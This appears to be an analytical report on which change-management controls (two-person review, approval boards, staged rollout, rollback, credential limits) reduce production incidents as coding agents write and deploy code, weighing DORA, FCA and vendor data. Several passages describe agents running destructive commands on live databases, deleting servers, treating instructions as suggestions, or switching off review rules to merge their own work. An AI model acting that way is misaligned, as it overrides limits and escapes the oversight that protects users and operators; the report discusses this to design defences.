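# Which software change-management controls prevent incidents when coding agents deploy

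## How does a software change reach production, and where can an agent's change be stopped?

Software change management is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may change a live system, which checks come first, how fast the change spreads and how to undo it. Production is the live system that users depend on. A change is any alteration to its code, configuration, infrastructure or data structure, and an incident is an unplanned outage, degradation or loss of data in production. Because many incidents begin with a change, organisations have long used controls such as sign-off by a manager, review by a colleague, or weeks in December when nobody may release anything, nearly all of which were designed for changes written by people.

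Software changes are now often written by coding agents, AI systems that run commands and edit files to carry out many-step tasks with little or no human approval between steps. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, developers propose a change in a pull request, a request to merge it into the project's main version. More than 40% of the pull requests of September 2026, some 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes's *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's count doesn't measure the quality of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the AI company's own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. In November, Brian Yang of OpenAI described building the ChatGPT ads product with the company's Codex agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San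 Francisco 2026* (2026).

Less of this output reaches users than the raw counts suggest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated that adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised a developer's commits (recorded bundles of edits) by 180%, but releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to the work humans still do after the code is written, such as reviewing pull requests and launching the product. The paper came out in May, and GitHub dates the pick-up in activity to around June, so the gap may have narrowed since. Some controls sit in the same stages that slow agents' output, so a company that speeds up those stages may also remove checks that prevent incidents.

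### One fix, from task to rollback

Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges for delivery twice when a customer corrects an address, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The fix will normally go through a pipeline, the automated process that builds, tests and releases a change. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), described a thorough pipeline in a 2020 article, which AWS (2021) reprinted in a letter to the US standards agency NIST. A small firm may have little more than a test run and a deploy button.

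GitHub's own agent, as Demirer and colleagues describe it, starts on a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and uploads the result to a draft pull request. The edits sit on a branch, a separate line of the code, so they don't yet alter the shop. The control at this stage is the machine's boundary. If the machine holds no production credentials and the network blocks access to production, a bad command can damage only the workspace. The developer can also narrow the task in words ("touch only the delivery charge"), but this is a weaker control. In DX's *AI in engineering*, a 2026 podcast from a company that measures software teams, Justin Reock warned that an agent treats whatever people tell it "as a suggestion". An enforced control is a limit that the platform imposes whatever the agent decides.

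The change next goes into a pull request, where a second person can reject it. Two-person review requires someone other than the author to approve a change before it takes effect. At AWS, the pipeline enforces this rule by blocking deployment of any commit that no team member has approved. Everything after this review runs automatically, so it is the last manual approval before production. AWS reviewers check not only that the change is correct but also that the tests are sufficient, that existing monitoring covers the change, and that the team could easily roll it back.

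Many projects have no such gate or do not use it. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects, sampled 268 merged pull requests from the summer of 2026 and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer. The sample is small and covers only public code. Some companies add an automated reviewer, such as Anthropic, where Claude checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge.

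Merging puts the fix into the main version of the code and starts the pipeline. Some firms require heavyweight approval, which is sign-off by people outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board (CAB). In those firms, the fix would typically wait around this point for a decision. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a survey research programme that Google now runs, found no evidence that such approval lowers the share of changes that fail. A change freeze, when production changes are banned or need special permission, would also hold the fix here.

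The build stage compiles the code on a machine without network access and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of code against simulated versions of the components they interact with. If any of this fails, the fix goes no further. Otherwise, the pipeline installs it in several test copies of the shop, where integration tests place orders through the real interfaces. In the most realistic copy, the new code runs alongside the old for a while. This can expose faults that appear only when both versions are running, such as a new order format that the old code cannot read.

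Before deploying to production, the AWS pipeline makes two more checks. It holds the change back if an alarm is already active, because a new deployment could make a live problem worse. It also holds changes back at night, on weekends and on office holidays, and many teams block Fridays too. In effect, the software enforces a short freeze every week.

The fix reaches production in a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and expands it if measurements stay healthy. The first group is the canary, and Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service that stays on the old version "the control". At AWS, the canary is typically a single machine serving at most 10% of a region's requests. AWS then updates at most a third of the region's machines at a time. It starts with a low-traffic region, moves to a busy one where customers are likely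 to exercise all of the new code, and then deploys to later regions in larger groups.

After each stage, the pipeline monitors the change before continuing, for at least one hour after each canary, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. That is much longer than the ten minutes an agent may have spent writing the checkout fix, but the wait requires almost no human attention, and several sets of changes can be at different stages at once. Rollout can therefore handle a large increase in agents' changes more easily than human review can.

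Meanwhile, alarms track the share of failed requests, response times, processor and memory use, and errors in the logs. When any of these measures crosses its limit, the system pages the engineer on call and starts an automatic rollback to the previous version. Liguori wrote that the rollback is often already running by the time the engineer responds.

### Direct action, outside the pipeline

If the same agent also has a production credential, a password or key that makes its commands take effect on the live system, it has a second route to production. After repairing the checkout page, the agent could find 2,000 past orders that still carry the doubled charge and run a command on the live database to correct them. If the condition that selects those orders is wrong, the command could overwrite the delivery charge on every order the shop has ever taken. The agent could also delete a server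 while tidying up after its tests, mistaking the server that runs the shop for a temporary copy.

Both are direct actions, meaning commands run on production with live credentials, outside the pipeline. Neither produces a pull request, so nobody reviews the command and no tests run. A canary release can't limit the damage, because the command affects everything at once. Automated rollback can't undo it, because the code never changed. Most change-management controls act only on the pipeline, so a company can run every stage that AWS describes and still be exposed to direct actions. Agents have already destroyed live data this way.

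People give agents direct access to live systems because it saves time. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text for context and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag responsible. It confirmed a fix in about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Claude was this fast because it could act on the live system without a release in between. The cluster was training models, not serving customers, so a mistake would have done less harm than in a shop's order database.

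Access controls do restrain direct action. In the same letter to NIST, AWS advised government agencies to deploy through pipelines instead of by hand and to keep people away from live systems and data as far as possible. It recommended that operators who must get in use tools that offer only the minimum set of operations, and that agencies keep removing unused privileges. It also recommended that emergency ("break-glass") access expire and come with extra friction and closer monitoring. AWS was writing about human operators in 2021, but the advice applies to agents with little adjustment, because a database doesn't check whether a person or an agent is using a credential. Direct access can also undermine the pipeline, because an agent with administrator rights over the code repository could switch off the review rule and then merge its own work.

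### Preventing, limiting and shortening

A control can prevent a bad change from reaching production, limit its blast radius (how many users, systems or records it affects), or shorten the time the damage lasts.

Limiting how many customers a failure reaches and how long it lasts have effects that multiply, so these later jobs matter more than they may seem to. Suppose three bad changes reach production in a month, and each affects all 100,000 of the shop's customers for an hour. That makes 3 × 100,000 × 60, or 18 million customer-minutes of disruption. If a canary confines each failure to 10% of customers, the total drops to 1.8 million. If automated rollback also ends each failure after six minutes, the total drops to 180,000. To match that through prevention alone, tests and reviewers would have to stop 99 of every 100 bad changes they now miss. This calculation assumes that each failure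 shows up in the measurements while only the canary has the new code, and that returning to the old version ends the failure. Neither assumption holds for the overwritten orders, where the useful defences are withholding the credential beforehand and having a good backup afterwards.

| Control | Main job | How it does the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change freeze | Prevent, for a time | Holds changes back during a risky period |
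| Heavyweight approval | Prevent | Lets someone outside the team refuse |
| Two-person review | Prevent | Lets a second reader refuse before merging |
| Automated tests | Prevent | Stop a change that breaks expected behaviour |
| Small batches | Prevent and shorten | Leave less to check, and less to search when something breaks |
| Staged rollout | Limit | Exposes a few users or machines first |
| Automated rollback | Shorten | Restores the old version without waiting for a person |

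Small batches fit the scheme least neatly because they help both before and after release. Batch size is the amount of changed code, or the number of changes, in one deployment. Smaller changes are easier to reason about, move through delivery and recover from, according to Harvey in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Staged rollout depends heavily on rollback. If a canary release breaks checkout for a tenth of customers and can't be rolled back, checkout stays broken for them until someone fixes it.

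A company could extend some of these controls to cover actions an agent takes directly, outside the pipeline. A freeze could withdraw credentials as well as close the pipeline, and a platform could require a second person's approval before it runs a destructive command, though neither happens by default.

### Change fail rate and the number of incidents

The usual measure is the change fail rate, which Harvey defines for DORA as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention. If a team deploys 40 times in a month and three of those deployments need an immediate fix, such as a rollback or a patch, its rate is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

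However, the number of failures can rise even if the failure rate doesn't. Suppose agents double the shop's output from 40 to 80 deployments a month without changing the quality of the work. The rate stays at 7.5%, but failures rise from three to six a month. To get back to three, the shop would have to halve the rate to 3.75%. A manager could truthfully report that agents have not made changes any riskier, even though customers and on-call engineers now deal with twice as many failures.

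The failure rate also depends on batch size, even for the same code. If three of 40 changes are bad, releasing each change separately gives three failures in 40 deployments, or 7.5%. Releasing them in eight batches of five, with the bad changes in different batches, gives three failures in eight deployments, or 37.5%. Comparisons between teams, or of one team before and after it adopts agents, therefore need to account for batch size.

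The change fail rate may not count incidents caused by direct actions. Apache DevLake is an open-source tool that computes DORA measures. Its *DORA* documentation defines the rate as the number of deployments affected by incidents divided by the total number of deployments, so an incident that no deployment caused changes neither number. The shop's rate could still be 7.5% in the month when the agent overwrote every order in the database.

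## Does heavyweight approval reduce failed changes?

The case against heavyweight approval also rests on the change fail rate, the share of deployments that fail. Change advisory boards exist to stop bad changes, so companies that use them should have a lower rate. DORA's surveys of software teams between 2014 and 2019 found no sign of this, and engineers who want to abolish boards usually cite those surveys. The surveys are good evidence that boards slow teams down, but much weaker evidence that they prevent no failures.

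### What DORA measured

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on four annual surveys, from 2014 to 2017, with over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. Forsgren and colleagues emailed their own mailing lists, advertised on social media and asked readers to pass the survey on (snowball sampling). Respondents estimated the change fail rate of the main application or service they worked on. They also reported how often they deployed it, how long committed code took to reach production (lead time), and how long they took to restore service after an incident. Batch size is hard to compare across companies, so the surveys used deployment frequency as a stand-in, because a team that deploys more often puts less into each deployment.

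The book compared four approval arrangements, which *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on it, lists.

| Approval arrangement | What went with it |
| --- | --- |
| A manager or board outside the team approves every production change | Longer lead times, rarer deployments and slower recovery, but no correlation with change fail rate |
| Only high-risk changes need approval | No correlation with delivery performance |
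| Colleagues review each other's changes | Higher delivery performance |
| No approval process | Higher delivery performance |

Delivery performance covers both speed (lead time and deployment frequency) and stability (recovery time and change fail rate). *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*, another reader's notes, quotes the book's result for high-risk changes. Yates, in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, quotes the book's best-known verdict, that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". That verdict covers speed as well as stability, and the surveys detected no effect of outside approval on change fail rate alone.

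The book's first chapter lists having a board among the things that did not predict performance, but its second says that boards correlate negatively with both tempo and stability. Both statements can be true, since stability includes recovery time and a company can have a board that sees only some of its changes. But the book's result does not show that boards cause more failures.

For *Accelerate*, its 2019 State of DevOps report, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about change approval. It measured whether they needed heavyweight approval for significant changes, and whether they had a clear process, meaning that they knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted" and expected to get through them in good time. Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, the worst of four groups. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the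 best group.

The 2.6 ratio is less damning than it sounds, because low performers made up only 12% of the sample. If half of all respondents had heavyweight approval, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half. More than four in five teams with heavyweight approval would still have been in the better groups. Waiting for a board also almost inevitably lengthens lead time, which pulls a team towards the bottom group even if its changes never fail.

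DORA then tested whether more formal approval was linked to a lower change fail rate, and found no evidence that it was. It also tested the hypothesis that more approvals slow the process, which leads to larger and less frequent releases, and that these releases have a greater impact on production and so probably a higher change fail rate. DORA reported that the data supported this hypothesis.

These two results are hard to reconcile. If outside approval led to bigger releases, bigger releases led to more failures, and nothing else affected failures, then teams with outside approval should have had higher change fail rates. But the earlier surveys found no correlation. Perhaps boards prevent about as many failures as their batching causes, in which case a board that caused no batching would be worth having. Or perhaps the survey captured the early steps of this chain better than the last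 one, which DORA describes only as "likely". The report gives no effect size for either test, so readers can't tell which explanation fits better.

### What a regulator found in a million changes

All of this evidence comes from survey responses. In a foreword to the book by Forsgren and colleagues, the software engineer Martin Fowler wrote that he would have more confidence in the results once other teams had confirmed them by different methods. The closest check of this kind comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK.

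The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed over one million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and also drew on questionnaires and industry workshops, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* reports that the average firm made 35,000 changes that year, which implies a sample of roughly 30 firms.

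Only 1.6% of the changes resulted in an incident, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. That still amounted to 13,767 incidents, of which 14%, or about 1,900, affected customers. The Full FX reported that changes firms had classed as major were more than twice as likely to cause an incident as other changes. The FCA reported that failed changes caused a quarter of all high-severity incidents.

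Change approval boards approved over 90% of major changes, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021). Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the FCA's finding that the boards at some firms rejected no changes all year, which the FCA concluded "raises questions" about boards as a safeguard.

A board that approves almost every change can still be useful. Suppose a board sees 100 major changes and refuses five, and four of the 95 it approves cause incidents. If one of the refused changes would also have caused an incident, the board has prevented one incident out of five while approving 95% of changes. A board that refuses nothing is harder to defend, since any benefit has to come from other effects, such as teams preparing more carefully because they expect questions, or the board moving a release to a safer date.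 Approval counts don't measure either effect.

The incident rates are just as hard to interpret. Firms classify changes as major because they think them risky, so major changes should be expected to have a higher incident rate, and nobody knows how those changes would have fared without board review.

The regulator's records mostly agree with DORA on what accompanied successful changes. Team Topologies reports that frequent releases, automated infrastructure and modern architecture were among the key contributors. The Full FX lists reliance on manual review among the prime causes of failure, along with old technology and the size of changes.

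The FCA's evidence on governance points the other way. Regulation Tomorrow reported that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had higher success rates. *Digital glitches get stitches*, in Investment Executive, quotes the FCA as saying that robust governance can reduce the number and impact of incidents. Governance covers more than a board, including who owns a system, who may accept a risk and what testing a change needs. The correlation is also fragile because it comes from only about 30 firms, and those with long-established governance may simply have staff who have known their systems for years. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that formal control is useless.

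Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers a way to reconcile the two. Forrester argues that people misread *Accelerate* when they use it to dismiss change management altogether, because the book compares centralised with decentralised approval and never tests whether a company needs a change process. In Forrester's view, a team that tracks its failed changes already has a change process.

Some of DORA's own data suggests that a slow process can go with fewer failures than a careless one. In its 2018 survey report, *Accelerate*, 5% of teams released between once a month and twice a year. Their change fail rate was 16–30%, against 46–60% for low performers, who released more often. Organisations like these tell DORA that they use the extra time for testing and quality checks, and DORA conceded that for the most part this approach does reduce failures. But these teams also took longer to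 recover than any other group, between one and six months, and DORA labelled them "misguided performers". DORA did not report how many of them had approval boards, so the result concerns caution in general.

### How much "no evidence" can prove

The weakest point in DORA's finding is its coarse measure of failure. Respondents chose their change fail rate from a short list of bands, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. An approval board could have cut a team's failure rate from 12% to 3% without changing the team's answer. In 2019, the typical elite, high and medium performers all fell into this band. A typical firm in the FCA's sample, at 1.6%, would too, with or without its board. The comparison is rough because the FCA counted incidents, while DORA counts any change that needs a remedy. But most of the differences a bank cares about fall within this band.

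The answers also depend on what people notice. Toby Weston, who helped run the DORA survey at Deutsche Bank, warned in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams might judge themselves more harshly, while less mature ones might overestimate their abilities. If boards are more common among teams that overrate themselves, the surveys would make boards look better than they are. Differences in record-keeping could make boards look worse than they are, because a company with a board usually logs every change and can trace an incident back to it, whereas a team with no approval process may never connect the two. We can't tell from the surveys which effect is larger.

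DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, and Yates describes boards that companies formed after a run of failed deployments. Both mean this as criticism, but it also undermines the comparison between teams with and without boards. If it is mainly teams with fragile systems that get boards, they should have more failures than other teams. If they have about the same number, the boards could have done nothing, or they could have reduced a high number of failures to an average one.

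DORA checked whether industry and company size explained performance. Size explained some of it, as organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributed partly to heavyweight process and partly to tightly coupled systems. Neither industry nor size measures how fragile a particular system is. Forsgren and colleagues reported that an application's age didn't predict performance, which would weaken the objection if age were a good guide to fragility. However, the FCA found that firms relying more on old infrastructure had more trouble with their changes, according to Investment Executive. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the surveys may not have been precise enough to detect a risk that appeared in the change records.

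Forsgren and colleagues wrote that causal analysis generally needs randomised studies and that they did not have the data for it. They instead tested whether relationships predicted by theory appeared in survey answers. But their book, *Accelerate*, and the later reports use "drives" and "impacts" for these relationships, which readers naturally take as causal claims. *A review of Accelerate*, written by a software engineer, calls the book's claim to scientific validation questionable for similar reasons, but finds most of its high-level recommendations fine.

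The 2019 statistics are also less firm than they look. Most relationships in DORA's model were significant at p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than once in a thousand times. The link between change approvals and delivery performance met only the usual threshold of p < 0.05, or less than once in twenty times. DORA reported a 3% margin of error, but that calculation assumes random sampling, and DORA's snowball sample wasn't random. DORA acknowledged that it probably reached only organisations familiar with DevOps, a movement whose followers tend to regard outside approval as waste.

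Change fail rate had long fitted poorly with DORA's other measures. In 2016, medium performers reported more failures (31–45%) than low performers (16–30%), and Forsgren and colleagues could only guess at the reason. In 2024 DORA revised its set of measures because of this poor fit and added a rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix a bug users have encountered. This matters for the 2.6 figure because "low performer" is based on a combination of measures, and change fail rate, the one that bears on prevention, fitted worst with the rest.

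My reading of the evidence would be too generous to boards if it stopped there, because nothing in either study shows that they work.

There is good evidence that approval boards cause delay, both from the surveys and because changes have to wait for a meeting. The claim that boards fail to reduce failures is plausible but unproven, and the claim that they increase failures is weaker still. A company that keeps a board is therefore accepting slower changes, though nobody has shown that the board prevents failures.

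### Which steps depend on a human author

DORA's guidance on change approval explains the findings as a cycle. Approvers are too removed from the code to understand what a change will do, and waiting for them delays changes. Delayed changes accumulate into larger releases, which are riskier. When a release fails, management adds more approval, which causes more delay. All the evidence for this explanation comes from years when people wrote the changes, and some of its steps apply to coding agents more than others.

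Outside approval may be more valuable for agent-written changes than it was in DORA's surveys. DORA found that outside approvers added nothing measurable to what the author and the team already knew, but when an agent writes a change, possibly nobody has thought it through. In Amplifying's sample of public projects, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. An outside approver might then be the first person to look at the change instead of the third, and could catch mistakes that a human author would have caught alone. A reviewer who knows the code, which is DORA's preferred alternative, should still catch more, because a board member unfamiliar with the code understands a change no better when an agent wrote it.

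A board can also help by making the author of a change prepare, but this effect is probably weaker when the author is an agent. Yates describes meetings where members ask the same two questions about every change: will it cause downtime, and is there a rollback plan? A developer who will be called at night if the change fails has a reason to check before answering. An agent can write a convincing rollback plan in seconds, whether or not anyone has tried it. The same applies to forms. Team Topologies quotes a Morgan Stanley manager as saying that one engineer there counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code. An agent could complete many of those steps with little effort, which would spare people much of the work but also remove whatever care the paperwork used to force. To keep the benefit, a board would have to ask for evidence an agent can't simply write,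 such as the pipeline's record of a successful rollback.

Approval delay depends on when the approvers meet, so it is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the change. In Yates's example, a weekly board can hold up an hour's work for 168 hours. Agents can, however, lengthen the queue. Suppose a board spends an hour a week on ten changes, or six minutes on each. If the number of changes rose by 180%, as commits did in the study by Demirer and colleagues, the board would have to cover 28 in the same hour, at about two minutes each. It would then have to meet for longer, let the queue grow or approve more changes with little review. The FCA's approval rates suggest that many boards were already close to doing the last of these.

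However, some of the harm from delay comes from developers forgetting the details of their changes, so that they need longer to find the fault when a change fails a week later. An agent normally begins a task by reading the code afresh, so it probably loses less by waiting, provided that somebody has recorded why the change was made.

Whether delayed changes turn into large releases depends on the release process. Teams bundle changes when each release takes effort or has to fit into a fixed window. If a pipeline released approved changes one at a time, a weekly board meeting would lead to a weekly run of small releases, whether people or agents wrote the changes. If a company bundles changes, agents make the bundles bigger. Any added risk from larger releases comes from how pieces of software interact, and depends little on who wrote them.

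The argument that approval boards cause delay and batching applies at least as strongly to agents as to people. There is less support for applying the claim that boards catch no problems to agents, because DORA tested it on teams that mostly understood their own code.

DORA's evidence against approval is also weakest where approval is required only for high-risk changes. In the book's comparison, that policy was not correlated with delivery performance. DORA advises against treating all changes equally and recommends flagging high-risk ones for extra scrutiny. It also keeps a role for boards in coordinating teams and in decisions that trade speed to market against business risk.

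For agents, a narrow approval rule would most obviously apply to direct actions, such as the command that was meant to correct 2,000 orders and could overwrite all of them. DORA's argument against approval concerns releases that grow while they queue. A single destructive command doesn't grow, and if it goes wrong there is no canary or code rollback to fall back on, so a short wait is minor compared with restoring a database. The approver would need to understand the command and answer within minutes, so an on-call colleague would be more suitable than a board that meets weekly.

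## Do more changes fail when AI writes the code?

Teams that use more AI tend to have more production failures in total, but it is less certain that individual changes have become more likely to fail. Nearly all the evidence concerns developers working with AI, not coding agents that release changes on their own. Much of it comes from companies that benefit when AI-written code looks risky, because they sell tools for measuring, testing or debugging software.

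### Builds, reviews and a poll from summer 2026

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), summarised more than 22 million of these runs from August 2026. The share of runs that passed on main branches (the main versions of projects) had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were also repairing broken main branches sooner, even though they ran more checks each time.

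A failed build is a bad change that the pipeline caught before production, so neither the five-year low nor the recovery shows whether more or fewer bad changes reached users. But the recovery is a reason to be careful with older numbers, because CircleCI describes the start of 2026 as a time of oversized changes and broken builds, and the best-known figure on AI and incidents comes from an analysis that ends in March.

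*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, has the strongest research design. It uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compares how a firm's work changed after adoption with how work changed over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of trends that affect every firm. It can't remove the effect of something else that happened at a firm just as it adopted, such as a hiring push. Stripe, Harvard and Schmidt Sciences funded the work. Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, supplied the data and checked the manuscript only for proprietary information.

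After firms adopted agents, a larger share of their code changes needed revision, and reviews took longer and drew more comments. Agent-written changes may contain more faults, although reviewers may also check code more closely when they know an agent wrote it. Faults caught in review don't cause incidents, and these measures can't show how many faults reviewers missed.

Undo, which sells debugging software, polled 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, and 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, according to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The leaders all worked at large American or British companies with mission-critical software and complex codebases, so they don't represent the industry.

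Undo's 81% would be unsurprising even if AI-written changes were no riskier than others. Suppose AI writes 40% of a company's changes, and four changes cause incidents in six months. If all changes are equally risky, the chance that AI wrote at least one of those four is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. A large company probably has many more than four incidents, so the chance would be close to 100%. To show whether AI-written changes are riskier, Undo would have needed a matching figure for human-written code.

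### The 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request

The most quoted figure comes from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Faros, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, analysed two years of its customers' records, covering 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, monthly incidents by 57.9% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%.

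Comparing each team with itself prevents lasting differences between teams from distorting the result, as they may have distorted DORA's findings on approval boards. However, a team's quarters of highest AI use will usually be its most recent, so anything else that changed over the two years, such as a growing customer base or better incident logging, can look like an effect of AI. Faros also published only statistically significant results, so readers don't see which measures showed no significant change.

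A bigger problem with the 242.7% is that it doesn't fit Faros's other numbers. Faros found that pull requests merged per developer rose by 16.2%. A team that used to merge 1,000 pull requests a month and have ten incidents would now, with the same number of developers, merge 1,162 and have 15.8 incidents, a 36% increase in incidents per pull request. For that ratio to rise by 242.7% with 15.8 incidents, the team would have to merge only about 460 pull requests.

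One possible explanation is that the figures come from different sets of teams, since not every company records everything. Another is the averaging method. Suppose two teams each have 100 pull requests before and 100 after. One goes from one incident to six, an increase of 500%, and the other goes from 20 to 18, a fall of 10%. The average of the two percentages is an increase of 245%, but the teams' combined incidents rose only 14%, from 21 to 24. If Faros averaged in this way, a few teams that started with almost no incidents could account for most of the headline figure.

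Change size also matters, because the average pull request grew by 51.3% and a larger change has more places to go wrong. A rough calculation per changed line, again holding the number of developers constant, gives very different results depending on which of Faros's figures it starts from.

| Starting point | Incidents per pull request | Incidents per changed line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faros's published ratio | +242.7% | about +127% |
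| Faros's monthly incidents and merge rate | about +36% | about −10% |

If the lower row is closer to the truth, AI-assisted code was no worse per line, and the extra incidents came from writing more of it and merging it in larger pieces. If the upper row is closer, either the code or the checks on it got much worse. Both calculations multiply averages that may come from different teams, so neither is precise. Faros AI says it plans to examine whether the increase persists after adjusting for size. Until then, I'd treat the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents as the more useful number, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts pull requests.

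Even a real increase in failures per change would not prove that AI writes worse code. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% in the same data, so weaker checking may explain part of the increase. In the tenth of the dataset where Faros could count deployments, deployment frequency fell by about 11% while developers merged more code. Each deployment therefore probably contained more changes, which raises the change fail rate even if each change is no more likely to fail.

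The Faros ratio doesn't establish the probability that a merged pull request leads to an incident, although Faros also describes it that way. The incident counts come from incident management systems, which record outages whatever their cause, so an outage that an agent causes directly, without a pull request, can raise the ratio.

### DORA's surveys, and figures that DORA never reported

DORA's evidence is older, but DORA has less reason to exaggerate the danger. Its latest published annual survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and drew responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Google runs DORA and sells AI coding tools, and DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) also lists platinum and gold sponsors. A finding that AI use is associated with more failures goes against Google's commercial interest, so it is somewhat more credible.

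DORA found that more changes fail with greater AI use. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) linked greater AI use to lower stability, but also to higher throughput, meaning more changes delivered faster. In 2024, DORA had linked AI use to lower stability without the gain in throughput.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2026) examined ten outcomes and found that instability had the second-largest association with AI use, after individual effectiveness. The association is modest. DORA's chart shows it in standard deviations, on an axis that ends at 0.2. If instability follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 would move an average team from the 50th percentile of instability to about the 58th. DORA's instability measure combines change fail rate with rework rate, so the association could reflect failed changes, unplanned bug fixes or both.

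The 2026 report is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools. It restates the 2025 results and contains no new survey. In its sample calculator, a hypothetical company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56 after adopting AI, while its change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, the annual cost of failed deployments rises from $1 million (50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000) to $1.344 million.

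The 6% is an assumption, as InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) notes, and users of the calculator can replace it with their own. The six extra deployments would have cost $120,000 even at a 5% rate, so volume alone accounts for about a third of the increase. Many companies have added far more than six deployments. AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as a result.

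Other writers have credited Faros's figures to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the DORA guide, lists a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents among DORA's findings, next to the calculator's 5% and 6%. The first two figures aren't in DORA's guide, but they match those in Faros's report. Since 2025, people have also often credited DORA with the claim that developers using AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents both numbers as Faros's own, from two months before DORA's report came out.

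The mix-up may lead readers to think that a large independent survey confirmed the vendor's number. It also hides a disagreement between the two organisations that affects which controls to choose. Harvey and DeBellis argue that a larger volume of changes leads to instability where a team lacks strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. Faros reports that teams with strong engineering practices deteriorated as much as the rest, and argues that surveys miss this because developers feel productive long before the incidents show up.

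Faros has a point about surveys, but its findings don't include separate figures for strong and weak teams, so readers can't check how similar the two groups were. DORA's explanation fits its survey, but it is also based on correlations. Neither has shown what would happen to a team's failures if the team improved only its tests.

### Agents that deploy on their own

Few of the people in these datasets were handing whole tasks to agents, let alone deployments. In DORA's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents had never used an autonomous agent mode, according to TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research*. In Faros's data, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests, but Faros counted only those that an agent wrote and submitted without a person starting the work, a narrower definition than GitHub's. Many of Faros's developers used agents to edit files, but a person usually started the work and decided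 when to submit it.

Faros predicts that all its measures would get far worse without the developer who starts each task. That is plausible, because this developer often notices when the result makes no sense. But Faros has almost no data on changes made without one, and the tools are now different. An agent that runs the tests and fixes its own mistakes before submitting could produce fewer broken changes than a developer who hurriedly accepts AI suggestions. The recovery in CircleCI's data is consistent with such an improvement, though the data don't separate agents' changes from people's.

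Nobody assigned AI tools to teams at random. Teams that adopt them heavily may be under more pressure to release, or may work on newer products that break more often. Teams without AI are also becoming harder to find for comparison. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* reports that adoption across the industry has been above 90% since the first quarter of 2026, and the few teams still without AI are probably unusual in other ways.

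A more direct test would compare how often a team reverts agent-written and human-written pull requests from the same project, or traces incidents to them. Neither DORA nor Faros does this. The test would remove differences between companies, but not differences between tasks. Suppose a team reverts four of every 100 changes from each group, but gives agents only its simplest tasks, where it would have reverted just two of every 100 human-written changes. The agents would look as safe as people, even though their changes were twice as likely to be reverted as human changes on the same tasks.

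A company could deal with this by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and people, with the same review and rollout for both. But it would need about 8,000 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the change fail rate from 5% to 6% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The company in DORA's calculator deploys 56 times a year. Detecting even a doubling, from 5% to 10%, would take more than 400 deployments in each group, so a small team that sees no change in its failure rate after adopting agents has learned very little about whether they are safe.

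## How have coding agents caused production incidents?

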